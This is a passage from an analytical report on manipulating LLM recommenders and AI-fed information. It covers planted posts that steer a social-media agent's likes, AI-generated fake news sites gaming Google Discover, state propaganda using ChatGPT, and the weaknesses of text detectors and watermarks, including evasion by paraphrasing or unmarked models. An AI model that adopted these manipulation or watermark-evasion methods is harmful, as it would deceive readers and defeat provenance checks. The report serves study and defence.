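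The simulation favoured the attacker in some ways. Unlike a real feed, it added no new posts and ignored posts' age and popularity. The recommender also never showed a post again once the agent had liked it. Over 400 rounds the agent saw 4,000 posts, counting repeats. If it liked a tenth of them, it would have used up about 400 of the most relevant posts, and less relevant ones would have moved up even without the trap. The likes do seem to matter as well, since later planted posts appeared sooner when the researchers gave likes more weight.

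The planted posts also used persuasive sentences, such as claims of expertise or popularity. GPT-5.4-mini liked 18.4% of the posts with a claim of expertise, 12.1% of those with a claim of popularity, and 6.0% of the most relevant ordinary posts. DeepSeek V4 Pro liked between 12% and 13% of each kind. An unsupported claim of expertise can therefore sway some agents more than others.

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenClaw, an agent program that people use to manage real accounts, and planted posts again took up a large part of the feed, which was still simulated. The researchers don't report a detection test, but the attack might be fairly easy to spot because it needs dozens of closely related posts aimed at one person's biography.

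Results from films and simulated feeds may not carry over to AI search or to shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, which Wang and colleagues list among the LLM recommenders already in use. A shop's assistant could check a seller's claims against sales and returns, which are harder to fake than text. An assistant that searches the open web has less data to check claims against, and anyone can publish a page for it to find.

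## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

Google has recommended invented news stories to millions of people in Britain and France, and Russian and Iranian propagandists have used ChatGPT. In the documented cases, bought clicks, revived web addresses and false identities seem to have done more to spread the text than carefully tuned wording. There is plenty of evidence that false or machine-written text reaches people, but much less about whether they believe it or are harmed by it.

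### Invented rules in a news feed

Google Discover is a feed on Android phones and in Google's apps that recommends articles based on a person's searches and other activity. When people click through to an article, the site earns money from the ads on its pages. In *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (July 2025), Waugh reported that Discover had recommended false stories from AI-generated French sites. One claimed that banknotes would disappear in October 2025, and another that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine.

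By October, similar stories were among the most successful on Discover in Britain. *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) describes one that announced new driving licence rules for people over 62. Software that tracks Discover estimated its views at 41 million. Two false stories about a higher state pension age drew more than 10 million.

The figure of 41 million is uncertain because Discover shows each person a different feed, and outsiders can only estimate what it displays. A view may also mean only that someone scrolled past the headline. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the story still had about 4 million views. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted the stories, said he had not known these tools to exaggerate. The estimate doesn't show how many people believed the story or changed their plans because of it.

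It isn't clear that an LLM wrote the October stories. The evidence is better for a November story that people over 60 would get free television licences. According to Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, it came from the site "mountainbrooksolarproject" and was visible to 2.95 million people. Pangram, a machine-text detector, rated it "fully AI generated". This is only one detector's result for one article, but it is consistent with the near-copies of the story that appeared on other sites. A false story about bus passes appeared on dozens of sites at once.

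Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who investigates such sites for the technology news site Next, described to Waugh how their operators get into Discover:

1. They buy an expired web address that Google News or Discover used to index.
2. They set up a site that loads quickly on phones.
3. They look for subjects that are popular on social networks and generate several articles about each, with large pictures and alarming headlines.
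4. They post the links in Facebook groups or pay for fake clicks, so that Google's software treats the stories as popular. They call this the "spark".

Only the third step involves writing. The first uses the reputation of a site that no longer exists, and the fourth fakes an audience, much as a shilling attack does. Coles thought the detail in the British stories made them seem reliable. That detail would help convince people only after the headline had led them to click.

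### Invented news and mass-produced news

Manach's count of AI-generated news sites in French rose from about 75 in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025 and 8,300 that November. It was more than 15,000 in July 2026 (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*) and about 20,000 by November 2026. The count includes only the sites he has found, so its growth reflects his searching as well as the number of new sites. He began alone, then worked with journalism students and later with fact-checkers from the newspaper *Libération*.

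Many of the sites also share an operator. Fewer than 300 operators launched more than 75% of them, and some run over 100 sites each.

Manach looks at how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, who owns the site's web address, and which other sites share its advertising account. He also looks for the formatting and tone typical of LLMs. He doesn't use machine-text detectors, which he considers too prone to error. His checks give good evidence about how a site operates, but they can't show who wrote each article.

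It also doesn't show that the articles are false. Many of the early sites translated stories from outlets such as *Politico* or *Euronews*, or had an LLM paraphrase them to avoid accusations of copying. If one of these sites paraphrases a correct report that Ashcombe's library will close at 5 p.m. on weekdays, its readers learn something true, and the main victim is the newspaper that did the reporting, which loses advertising income. If the site falsely adds that the library will also close on Saturdays, it harms its readers too.

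Some falsehoods are not deliberate lies. Manach told Jordaan about one operator who published thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat. According to Manach, the AI had made up the accusations. The operator may not have known that any particular article was false, but chose to publish without checking.

Manach's totals don't separate accurate articles from false ones, so the 20,000 AI-generated sites may not all publish fake news. He says most exist to earn advertising money, not to spread disinformation.

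### How much do people read?

Médiamétrie, the company that measures French media audiences, tracks the browsing of 20,000 volunteers. In December 2025, Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, presented its results for sites on Next's list that had been among the 1,000 that Discover recommended most. In October 2025, 15.7 million people visited at least one of the sites, or about a quarter of the French population. Daily figures show how brief the visits were:

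| | News sites | AI-generated sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors per day | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Time per visitor per day | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Pages per visitor per day | 10 | 3 |
| Time per page | 68 s | 25 s |

In total, people spent only about 1% as much time on the AI-generated sites as on news sites. A 25-second visit is long enough to read a headline and a few sentences, so a false headline could still mislead. But on a given day, 84% of visitors to the AI-generated sites also visited a news site, compared with 36% of all internet users.

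People aged 50 and over made up about 74% of these sites' daily visitors, compared with 64% for news sites. False stories about pensions and driving licences may therefore suit these sites' existing audience.

About 77% of visits came just after a visit to a Google site, which suggests Google was the main source of traffic. However, Médiamétrie recorded which site people visited before, not whether they clicked a link there. The sites were also on the list because Discover had recommended them. A random sample of Next's full list might have relied on Google less, and would surely have had far fewer readers per site.

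Manach told Jordaan that the monthly audience had reached 23 million by April 2026, or almost 40% of French people. Some of that rise may come from counting more sites, since Médiamétrie had planned to go from measuring about 250 sites to 8,800.

Articles on these sites can also mislead people who never visit them. Manach found that human journalists had repeated an invented story that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list. Editors who trusted these sites may have added errors to the encyclopedia, though a sentence that cites one isn't necessarily false.

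### What Google did about it

In November 2025, Google told Waugh that it was working on a fix for this type of spam. On 5 February 2026, Google (2026) released a broad update to Discover, meant to reduce sensational content and clickbait and show more original articles from sites with expertise in their subject. Whether or not this was the promised fix, AI-generated sites still had a large French audience in April.

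Google removed nine of the most prominent French AI-generated news sites from Discover on the night of 3 November 2026. The details come from Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), which summarizes Next's reporting. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so it should carry less weight than Next's own article.

According to Le Fil IA, the nine sites supplied about 2% of the articles that Discover showed in France. Three belonged to the magazine publisher Reworld Media, and five to a contractor that works for the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*. None of the nine was an obscure site with a revived address. Some of the contractor's five used the newspapers' own web addresses. A newspaper's name could lead readers to trust such an article more than they should, given how it was produced, and perhaps lead a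 ranking system to rank it too highly.

Google emailed one of the publishers, accusing it of mass-producing content and of cloaking, which means showing search engines something different from what readers see. These charges concern how a site operates, so the removals are not evidence that the nine sites invented news, and they show little about how well Google can recognise a false story. A month earlier, Google had changed its rules to penalise invented authors and to require publishers to check AI-generated content for accuracy by hand.

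On 4 December 2026, Google explained its approach to "AI slop" in Discover at an event in Zurich. The term is a common name for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces a slide stating that Discover now uses signals from Google Search that "precisely target AI slop". Another slide describes an "eligibility gate", which keeps content out of Discover if it breaks Google's policies or fails a check for expertise and trustworthiness.

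Google said that user complaints and negative reactions had fallen substantially since the change. That is encouraging, but the slide gives no numbers, and complaints are a poor measure of false news because someone who believes an invented pension rule has no reason to complain. Schwartz also notes that a year earlier Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with Search, and suggests that articles in Discover are often too new for Search's usual signals to work.

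### Propagandists and their false fronts

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do, which gives it unusually direct evidence that an operation used an LLM. In October 2026 it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns whose accounts it had banned.

The first was a Russian operation in Latin America that mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators ran a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The staff were real people in the region who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published seemed to be the employees' own research rather than AI-generated text.

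According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the campaign's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI usually didn't see them create campaign material with it, but they did use it to fake leaked documents. In one case, they claimed to have used an email address that appeared to belong to a regional education authority.

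OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5, higher than that of any operation it had previously disrupted. Some of the operation's claims drew official denials, which shows that they reached people in public life. But some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports to their superiors, which they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. An official denial also doesn't show that the public believed the claim.

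The second operation was Iranian. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes nearly 100 articles that appeared under the names of seven fake Western journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished them. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seemed to attract little attention. An outlet that accepts an article gives it an audience and some credibility, which a comment from an unknown account lacks.

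Other Russian campaigns have presented themselves as experts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. An earlier OpenAI report covered a Russian network called Rybar, which used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* notes that OpenAI stressed how many people the accounts in such campaigns reached and how well the accounts worked together.

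OpenAI can't observe or ban people who run a model on their own computers. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes a Russian network called CopyCop, which wrote articles for more than 300 fake news sites using versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. This is good evidence that the network can produce a lot of text, but a site can publish thousands of articles that almost nobody reads.

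*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study by Wack and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what an LLM adds by examining a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted one. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were still persuasive. The LLM's main benefit thus seems to have been more text of similar quality, though other things about the site may have changed at the same time. The experiment also can't show how many people the site persuaded, because participants read the articles at the researchers' request.

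### More reviews, and more fake ones

Trustpilot, a business review website, removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024. The 2025 removals made up 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted that year, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Trustpilot's automated systems caught more than 90% of the reviews it removed.

Trustpilot's removals of fake reviews rose by 73% in a year, and the company warned that fraudsters were using AI to expand their operations. But removals can also rise because a company gets more reviews or becomes better at finding fakes. NewsIreland.EU doesn't report how many of the fakes an LLM wrote. The count also leaves out the fakes Trustpilot didn't catch, which are the ones most likely to mislead customers.

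Better evidence that LLMs have changed reviews comes from an accident of regulation. Italy restricted ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 while neighbouring countries did not. Nordqvist (2026), in *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds*, describes how Gu and Spann used this to compare TripAdvisor reviews of 1,930 Italian hotels with reviews of 2,979 hotels in Germany, France, Spain and Greece. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

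$$\text{effect of the restriction} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{during}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{during}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the average Italian review shrank from 80 words to 74 during the restriction, while the average review elsewhere grew from 80 to 82. The estimated effect is the Italian change minus the change elsewhere, or −6 − 2 = −8 words. Italy's change alone would understate the effect, because Italian reviews would presumably have grown by 2 words without the restriction.

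Gu and Spann found that access to ChatGPT was associated with more and longer reviews, particularly from people using desktop computers. The reviews were also more subjective and more extreme in sentiment. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI makes reviews easier to write.

The method assumes that Italian reviews would otherwise have changed in the same way as those in the other four countries. A holiday or a change in tourism that affected only Italy could break this assumption. Some Italians may also have used other writing tools during the restriction, which would make the estimated effect too small.

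Even if the estimate is right, it measures the use of LLMs in writing, not fraud. A guest who asks ChatGPT to translate an honest complaint and a hotel owner who invents a guest both add to the effect. The more extreme sentiment still matters for a recommender that uses review text. If an LLM turns "the room was fine" into "an unforgettable stay", the hotel may look better than it was, even though the guest is real and nobody planned an attack.

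### A fraud that an AI summary made more believable

The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as a professional American football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. According to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the pair allegedly met women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. The man also allegedly posted on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured San Francisco 49ers player.

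Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, his false posts occasionally led search engines and AI tools to wrongly identify him as a 49ers player. He seems to have noticed, since he posted a screenshot on Instagram of a Google AI Overview (the summary above search results) that made the same claim.

The process resembles the example of the imaginary rain jacket whose maker invented a test win, except that the false statements were social media posts, not pages written for the AI to find. There is also no evidence that an LLM wrote the posts. They may have had so much influence because few other sources mentioned the man.

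This case has the clearest financial harm of the cases described here, but the AI summaries can't account for all of it. The alleged fraud depended on personal relationships, and the documents say only that search engines and AI tools occasionally confirmed the lie. The summaries probably mattered most when a victim was about to discover the truth, because a wrong answer can do more damage then than in an article someone scrolls past.

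Waugh found that the false information about British pensions had also appeared in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results. Someone who doubted the story in Discover and searched for it could therefore have found a Google summary that seemed to confirm it.

### Has anyone tuned text to a ranking system?

There seems to be no documented case of a publisher or seller using the rank-optimised rewriting that works in the laboratory, in which a program learns from a recommender's rankings which wordings rank higher. In the closest example, Manach told Jordaan about a journalist who published 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the odds that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal would recommend one.

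This approach replaces skill with volume. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being recommended, one version would succeed 1% of the time, but 50 versions would give

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The true figure would be lower, because versions of one story tend to succeed or fail together. But LLMs make extra versions so cheap to produce that a publisher can profit even when the odds are poor, without knowing how the recommender works.

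Discover also takes readers' behaviour into account, which can favour deceptive articles. Manach says two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. He believes that people spent a long time on a deceptive article because they were examining it and writing complaints, and that Google's software counted this as interest. If he's right, readers who recognised the deception helped to spread it, but Google hasn't confirmed his explanation.

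The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody tunes text for rank, because outsiders see the headline a site published, not the versions it tested first. But French operators were selling video tutorials on how to "hack" Discover as early as 2023, and the methods Manach describes are simpler than tuning text. As long as expired addresses and bought clicks still work, most operators have little reason to train a model.

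## Does it help to detect that a machine wrote the text?

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Screening for machine-written text can still look attractive because platforms can't check every claim in every article and review. The best detectors now recognise unedited LLM text with very few false alarms, but their accuracy can fall sharply when a new model appears or when someone paraphrases the text.

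### Authorship is not truth

Here are four texts about the library in Ashcombe, which is cutting its weekday hours but not its Saturday hours:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A reporter writes that the library will close at 5 p.m. on weekdays. | A resident posts a made-up story that the library will stop opening on Saturdays. |
| Written by a machine | The local paper's LLM correctly summarises the council's decision. | A website has an LLM write a report that the library will stop opening on Saturdays. |

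Detecting that a machine wrote a text helps readers judge whether it is true only to the extent that machine-written text is false more often than human-written text. That difference probably varies a lot from place to place. Many of the AI-generated French news sites, for example, paraphrased accurate reporting. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, and most of those pages are probably not deceptive.

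### How detectors recognise machine text

The simplest detectors use word probabilities. One of the methods tested in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) runs a text through a language model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its words. This is perplexity in another form:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = -\log(\text{perplexity})$$

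A higher average log-probability means more predictable wording, which the detector treats as a sign that a machine wrote the text. "The mayor resigned yesterday" has a perplexity of 10, so it scores −2.3. Replacing "yesterday" with "sideways" lowers the score to −4.6. A detector with a cut-off of −3 would flag only the ordinary sentence, although a person could easily have written it.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, like the one Zellers and colleagues made from Grover. The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, pair human texts with LLM texts that closely match them, so the classifier can't do well just by learning which topics LLMs tend to write about.

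A watermark, by contrast, is a pattern that the company running the LLM puts into the text as the model writes. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This method chooses among the likely next words using a secret key and the preceding few words instead of a random number. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

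In a simplified version, the key and the preceding words give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The program draws two words according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely:

- Half the time, the program draws the same word twice, and that word has a 50% chance of scoring 1.
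- Half the time, it draws both words, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of them scores 1.

The chosen word therefore scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The scores may be reversed after different preceding words, so neither word becomes more common overall and readers notice nothing. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". Both draws give that word, so the watermark leaves no trace there.

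To test a text, someone with the key counts the words that score 1. If the average in watermarked text is 60%, the result depends heavily on length:

| Text | Words | Typical count if watermarked | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 12 | 7 | 39% |
| Short review | 66 | 40 | about 5% |
| Brief news item | 200 | 120 | 0.3% |
| Long article | 1,000 | 600 | less than one in a billion |

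Google DeepMind's method runs the contest in several rounds for each word, which leaves a stronger trace in the same number of words. The trace is still harder to detect in short texts than in long ones.

Rewording weakens the mark. If another LLM replaces half the words of the 200-word item, the typical count falls to 110, which unmarked text reaches about 9% of the time. The count would fall further in practice, because replacing a word also changes the scores of the words just after it. The AI researcher Raschka notes that rewording with an unmarked LLM can remove a watermark but may also make the text worse.

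### Good results on unedited text

Companies that sell detectors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% for Pangram and 99.76% for GPTZero. Some independent tests have found similar accuracy. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent LLMs, including news articles and Reddit posts. But a detector that makes no errors on 200 human texts could still have a true false alarm rate of about 1.5%. The human texts also came from a public benchmark, which the detectors' developers may have used.

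*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors on five kinds of text and eight model families. Pangram averaged 98.2% accuracy and GPTZero 90.9%, while the other five scored 89.7% or less.

Detectors also seem to raise few false alarms on ordinary people's writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted as AI use, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold.

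The detectors Pangram and GPTZero don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of the "human" articles but only 78% of the "AI" ones. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. But a newspaper accused of using AI because of one detector's result might be cleared by the other's.

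### New models and paraphrased text

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) is the most thorough test of how well detectors work on text from new models. They had 23 versions of LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list. The researchers trained their own detectors on these texts and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts.

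A detector trained on the same LLM version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The two exceptions were GPT-5, with 26.6% of rewrites caught, and Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, with 3.8%. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward.

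These failures seem to come largely from differences in vocabulary. The more two LLMs differed in how often they used particular words, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a correlation of −0.85). A detector's accuracy last year is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's models. Training on text from newer models can also make a detector worse on older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

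Using more detectors can also produce more false alarms. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram made a similar trade-off on the same abstracts. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. This is much worse than its perfect score in *Synthetic Sources*, perhaps because the rewrites stayed close to human originals, or because the models differed. Pangram has since replaced the version tested, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, anyone can download Muse-Glimmer, which makes it a natural choice for someone who wants to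 avoid detection.

Paraphrasing can have a similar effect without a new model. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) tested detectors in March 2025 on text by the Chinese LLM DeepSeek, before and after a paraphrasing tool had reworded it to sound more human:

| Detector | Accuracy on unedited text | Accuracy after "humanizing" |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 99.7% | 71% |
| QuillBot | 95.4% | 58% |
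| GPTZero | 94.1% | 52% |

Ordinary paraphrasing did less damage, lowering GPTZero's accuracy to 82.3%. These detectors have probably improved since then, but so have the paraphrasing tools.

There is less evidence about other languages, since Nakajima and Mizuno used only English. They also cite earlier work in which detectors wrongly flagged text by non-native English speakers more often than text by native speakers. A shop with customers from many countries could therefore have more false alarms than a test on polished scientific abstracts suggests.

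### A million reviews

Suppose a shop has a million reviews, 5% of them machine-written. Its detector catches 95% of the machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. It therefore flags 47,500 machine-written reviews and 9,500 human-written ones, or 57,000 in all. One in six flagged reviews was written by a human, despite the 1% false-alarm rate, because human-written reviews outnumber machine-written ones 19 to 1.

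But the shop wants to remove fake reviews, and some machine-written reviews come from real customers who described their experience and asked an LLM to write it up. Suppose that 80% of the machine-written reviews are honest in this way, and that 10% of all reviews are fake:

| Type of review | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, written by a person | 860,000 | 8,600 |
| Fake, written by a person | 90,000 | 900 |
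| Honest, written with an LLM | 40,000 | 38,000 |
| Fake, written with an LLM | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,000 |

Only 10,400 of the 57,000 flagged reviews, or 18%, are fake. If the shop deleted everything flagged, it would remove about a tenth of its fakes, along with 46,600 honest reviews. Flagged reviews are still nearly twice as likely to be fake as reviews overall, of which 10% are fake, so a flag might justify checking a review more closely, but not deleting it.

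A detector with fewer false alarms would barely help. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.02%, Pangram's rate on the scientific abstracts, the shop would wrongly flag only 190 human-written reviews. But 80% of flagged reviews would still be honest, because nearly all the honest reviews it flagged would have been written with an LLM. This result depends on the invented assumption that 80% of machine-written reviews are honest, and nobody seems to know the true share. With the original detector, most flagged reviews would be fake only if at least 59% of machine-written reviews were fake.

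The shop could try to spare customers who only polished their reviews, for instance by acting on the label "AI" but not on "mixed". This works only if detectors can tell light polishing from full generation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* concludes that they can't yet do this reliably enough to enforce rules that allow polishing. Sellers could also exploit this exemption by adding a few sentences of their own to each fake.

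### Why short texts are hardest

Short texts give any detector little evidence. LANCE's rewrites were harder to detect when they contained little more than a headline, and most of the detectors tested in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* required a minimum length. Yet recommenders often rank articles by headlines alone, and the fake reviews in Meng and colleagues' study averaged 66 words.

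If a shop uses the simplified watermark to flag every 66-word review with a count of 40 or more, it will catch only about half of the watermarked reviews, because 40 is a typical count for them and many will fall below it. It will also flag about 5% of unmarked reviews. If all 950,000 human-written reviews were this long, that would be roughly 47,500 false alarms.

Testing reviews together would work much better. Fifty fake reviews of 66 words each contain 3,300 words, more than enough for a clear result. But the shop would first need some other reason to think that those fifty belonged together.

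### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a voluntary way to comply, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Plain text can't carry the signed metadata that companies attach to images and other files, so signatories must watermark it unless it is very short. One of the Code's co-chairs puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Headlines and most of the reviews in Meng and colleagues'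 study would be shorter than that.

The law also exempts standard editing. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this includes grammar and spelling corrections, minor polishing and translation, but not summaries or substantive rewrites. A long review that an LLM wrote from a customer's notes therefore needs a mark, but spelling corrections to a customer's own review don't. Companies can mark more than the law requires. For example, Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word.

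Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when AI has written or altered a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. One example in the European Commission's guidelines (2026) is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, much like the Ashcombe report. The publisher can leave out the label if someone takes editorial responsibility and a person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and not just the grammar.

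This duty generally covers product descriptions only when they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The clothing brand Tarnwick could probably publish its false claim of a test win without an AI label. The claim could still be illegal, because EU consumer law prohibits misleading statements about a product's main characteristics whether or not an LLM wrote them.

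### Why marks bind honest users more

A propagandist can get around a watermark in several ways. The program adds the watermark while choosing words, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave that step out. The law doesn't exempt open-source systems, but it is hard to enforce against someone anonymous. The Russian network CopyCop was already using Llama models with the safeguards removed. An attacker can also use an unmarked model to reword text from a watermarked chatbot.

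Even unaltered text may lack a detectable watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that some older Claude models may not reliably watermark text if a user changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. A platform that assumed text without a watermark was written by a human would therefore help attackers.

Honest users have little reason to remove a mark showing that AI wrote their text, so they are more likely to be harmed by it. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) cites research in which disclosing AI authorship generally made people trust a text less. Hedrih found no loss of persuasiveness when political messages carried an AI label, so the effect may depend on the setting. If readers or recommenders penalise marked text, a newspaper that labels an accurate AI-written summary will lose readers to a site that publishes a false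 one without disclosing that AI wrote it.

For now, few platforms could run the test. The Code lets companies restrict watermark detectors for plain text to verified experts, because the results can mislead. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and for selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A watermark could still expose careless operators. If a fact-checker found Claude's mark throughout hundreds of long articles by a supposed team of local reporters, they would have good evidence that the site was hiding how it produced them, but would still need to check each story.

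## What can a system rely on besides the wording?

An LLM can reword a story for about a cent, so platforms need signals that cost more to fake. The main ones, roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake, are an account's behaviour, a purchase record or a publisher's reputation, and agreement among independent sources. Attackers can get around all of them, often by paying real people or buying something that already has a good reputation.

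### How an account behaves

To fake ordinary behaviour, an attacker needs many accounts that post at believable times about a believable mix of things, and careless operators don't manage this. Manach finds AI-generated news sites partly by how much their authors publish and at what hours. SemanticShield caught nearly all the fake accounts in its tests by looking for histories that no single customer would have.

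It is harder to say how much more posting patterns reveal than wording does. Researchers usually don't know for certain which reviews are fake, so they may have to estimate how suspicious each one is. If they base that estimate partly on posting patterns, any finding that those patterns reveal more than the wording does is partly circular.

A made-up score shows how large this problem can be. Suppose researchers calculate a review's suspiciousness as 0.7 times a posting score plus 0.3 times a content score, and the two scores are unrelated and vary equally. Posting patterns then account for

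$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%$$

of the variation in suspiciousness, even if neither score has anything to do with fraud. Researchers can avoid this by using evidence from outside the reviews, such as the payment records of a business that sells fakes.

Behavioural checks are easy to run because a platform already has the data, but they fail when real people are behind the accounts. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, describes sellers who recruit reviewers on sites such as Facebook and offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. A recruit can use an ordinary account with years of honest activity. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's consumer regulator accused one provider of supplying fake reviews to about 100 businesses, using both AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers from Telegram. Such a service can combine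 LLM-written text with the believable behaviour of real people.

Honest activity can also look suspicious. A restaurant that appears on television may get a year's worth of reviews in a weekend, much as it would if the owner had bought them.

### Proof of purchase

A shop can accept reviews only from people who bought the product, or give those reviews more weight. Someone writing fake reviews then has to place a real order for each invented customer.

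Suppose a torch sells for $20 and costs $6 to make, and the shop keeps $3 of each sale. The seller recruits a reviewer, refunds the $20 and pays a $5 commission. Including the cost of the torch, the seller spends $31 and gets $17 from the shop, so the review costs $14. That is far more than an LLM's text costs, but the seller makes $11 on every genuine sale. RAGAN's main test used 43 fake accounts. That many reviews would cost $602, which the profit from 55 extra sales would cover.

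Purchase records therefore work best against invented reviewers and are much weaker against customers whom the seller has rewarded, since a customer who got a discount still has a genuine receipt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, relied on reviews by its own employees and vendors, and by customers who got a free product or a discount in return.

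The check also excludes honest people who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere. For many services, a review site has no order to check, and details that look like proof of identity can be easy to fake. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ continue focus on Consumer Reviews Rule with complaint* describes a US case against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. According to the complaint, it created listings with nearby addresses and local phone numbers, and used pictures of real people to make its reviews look legitimate.

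### A publisher's past

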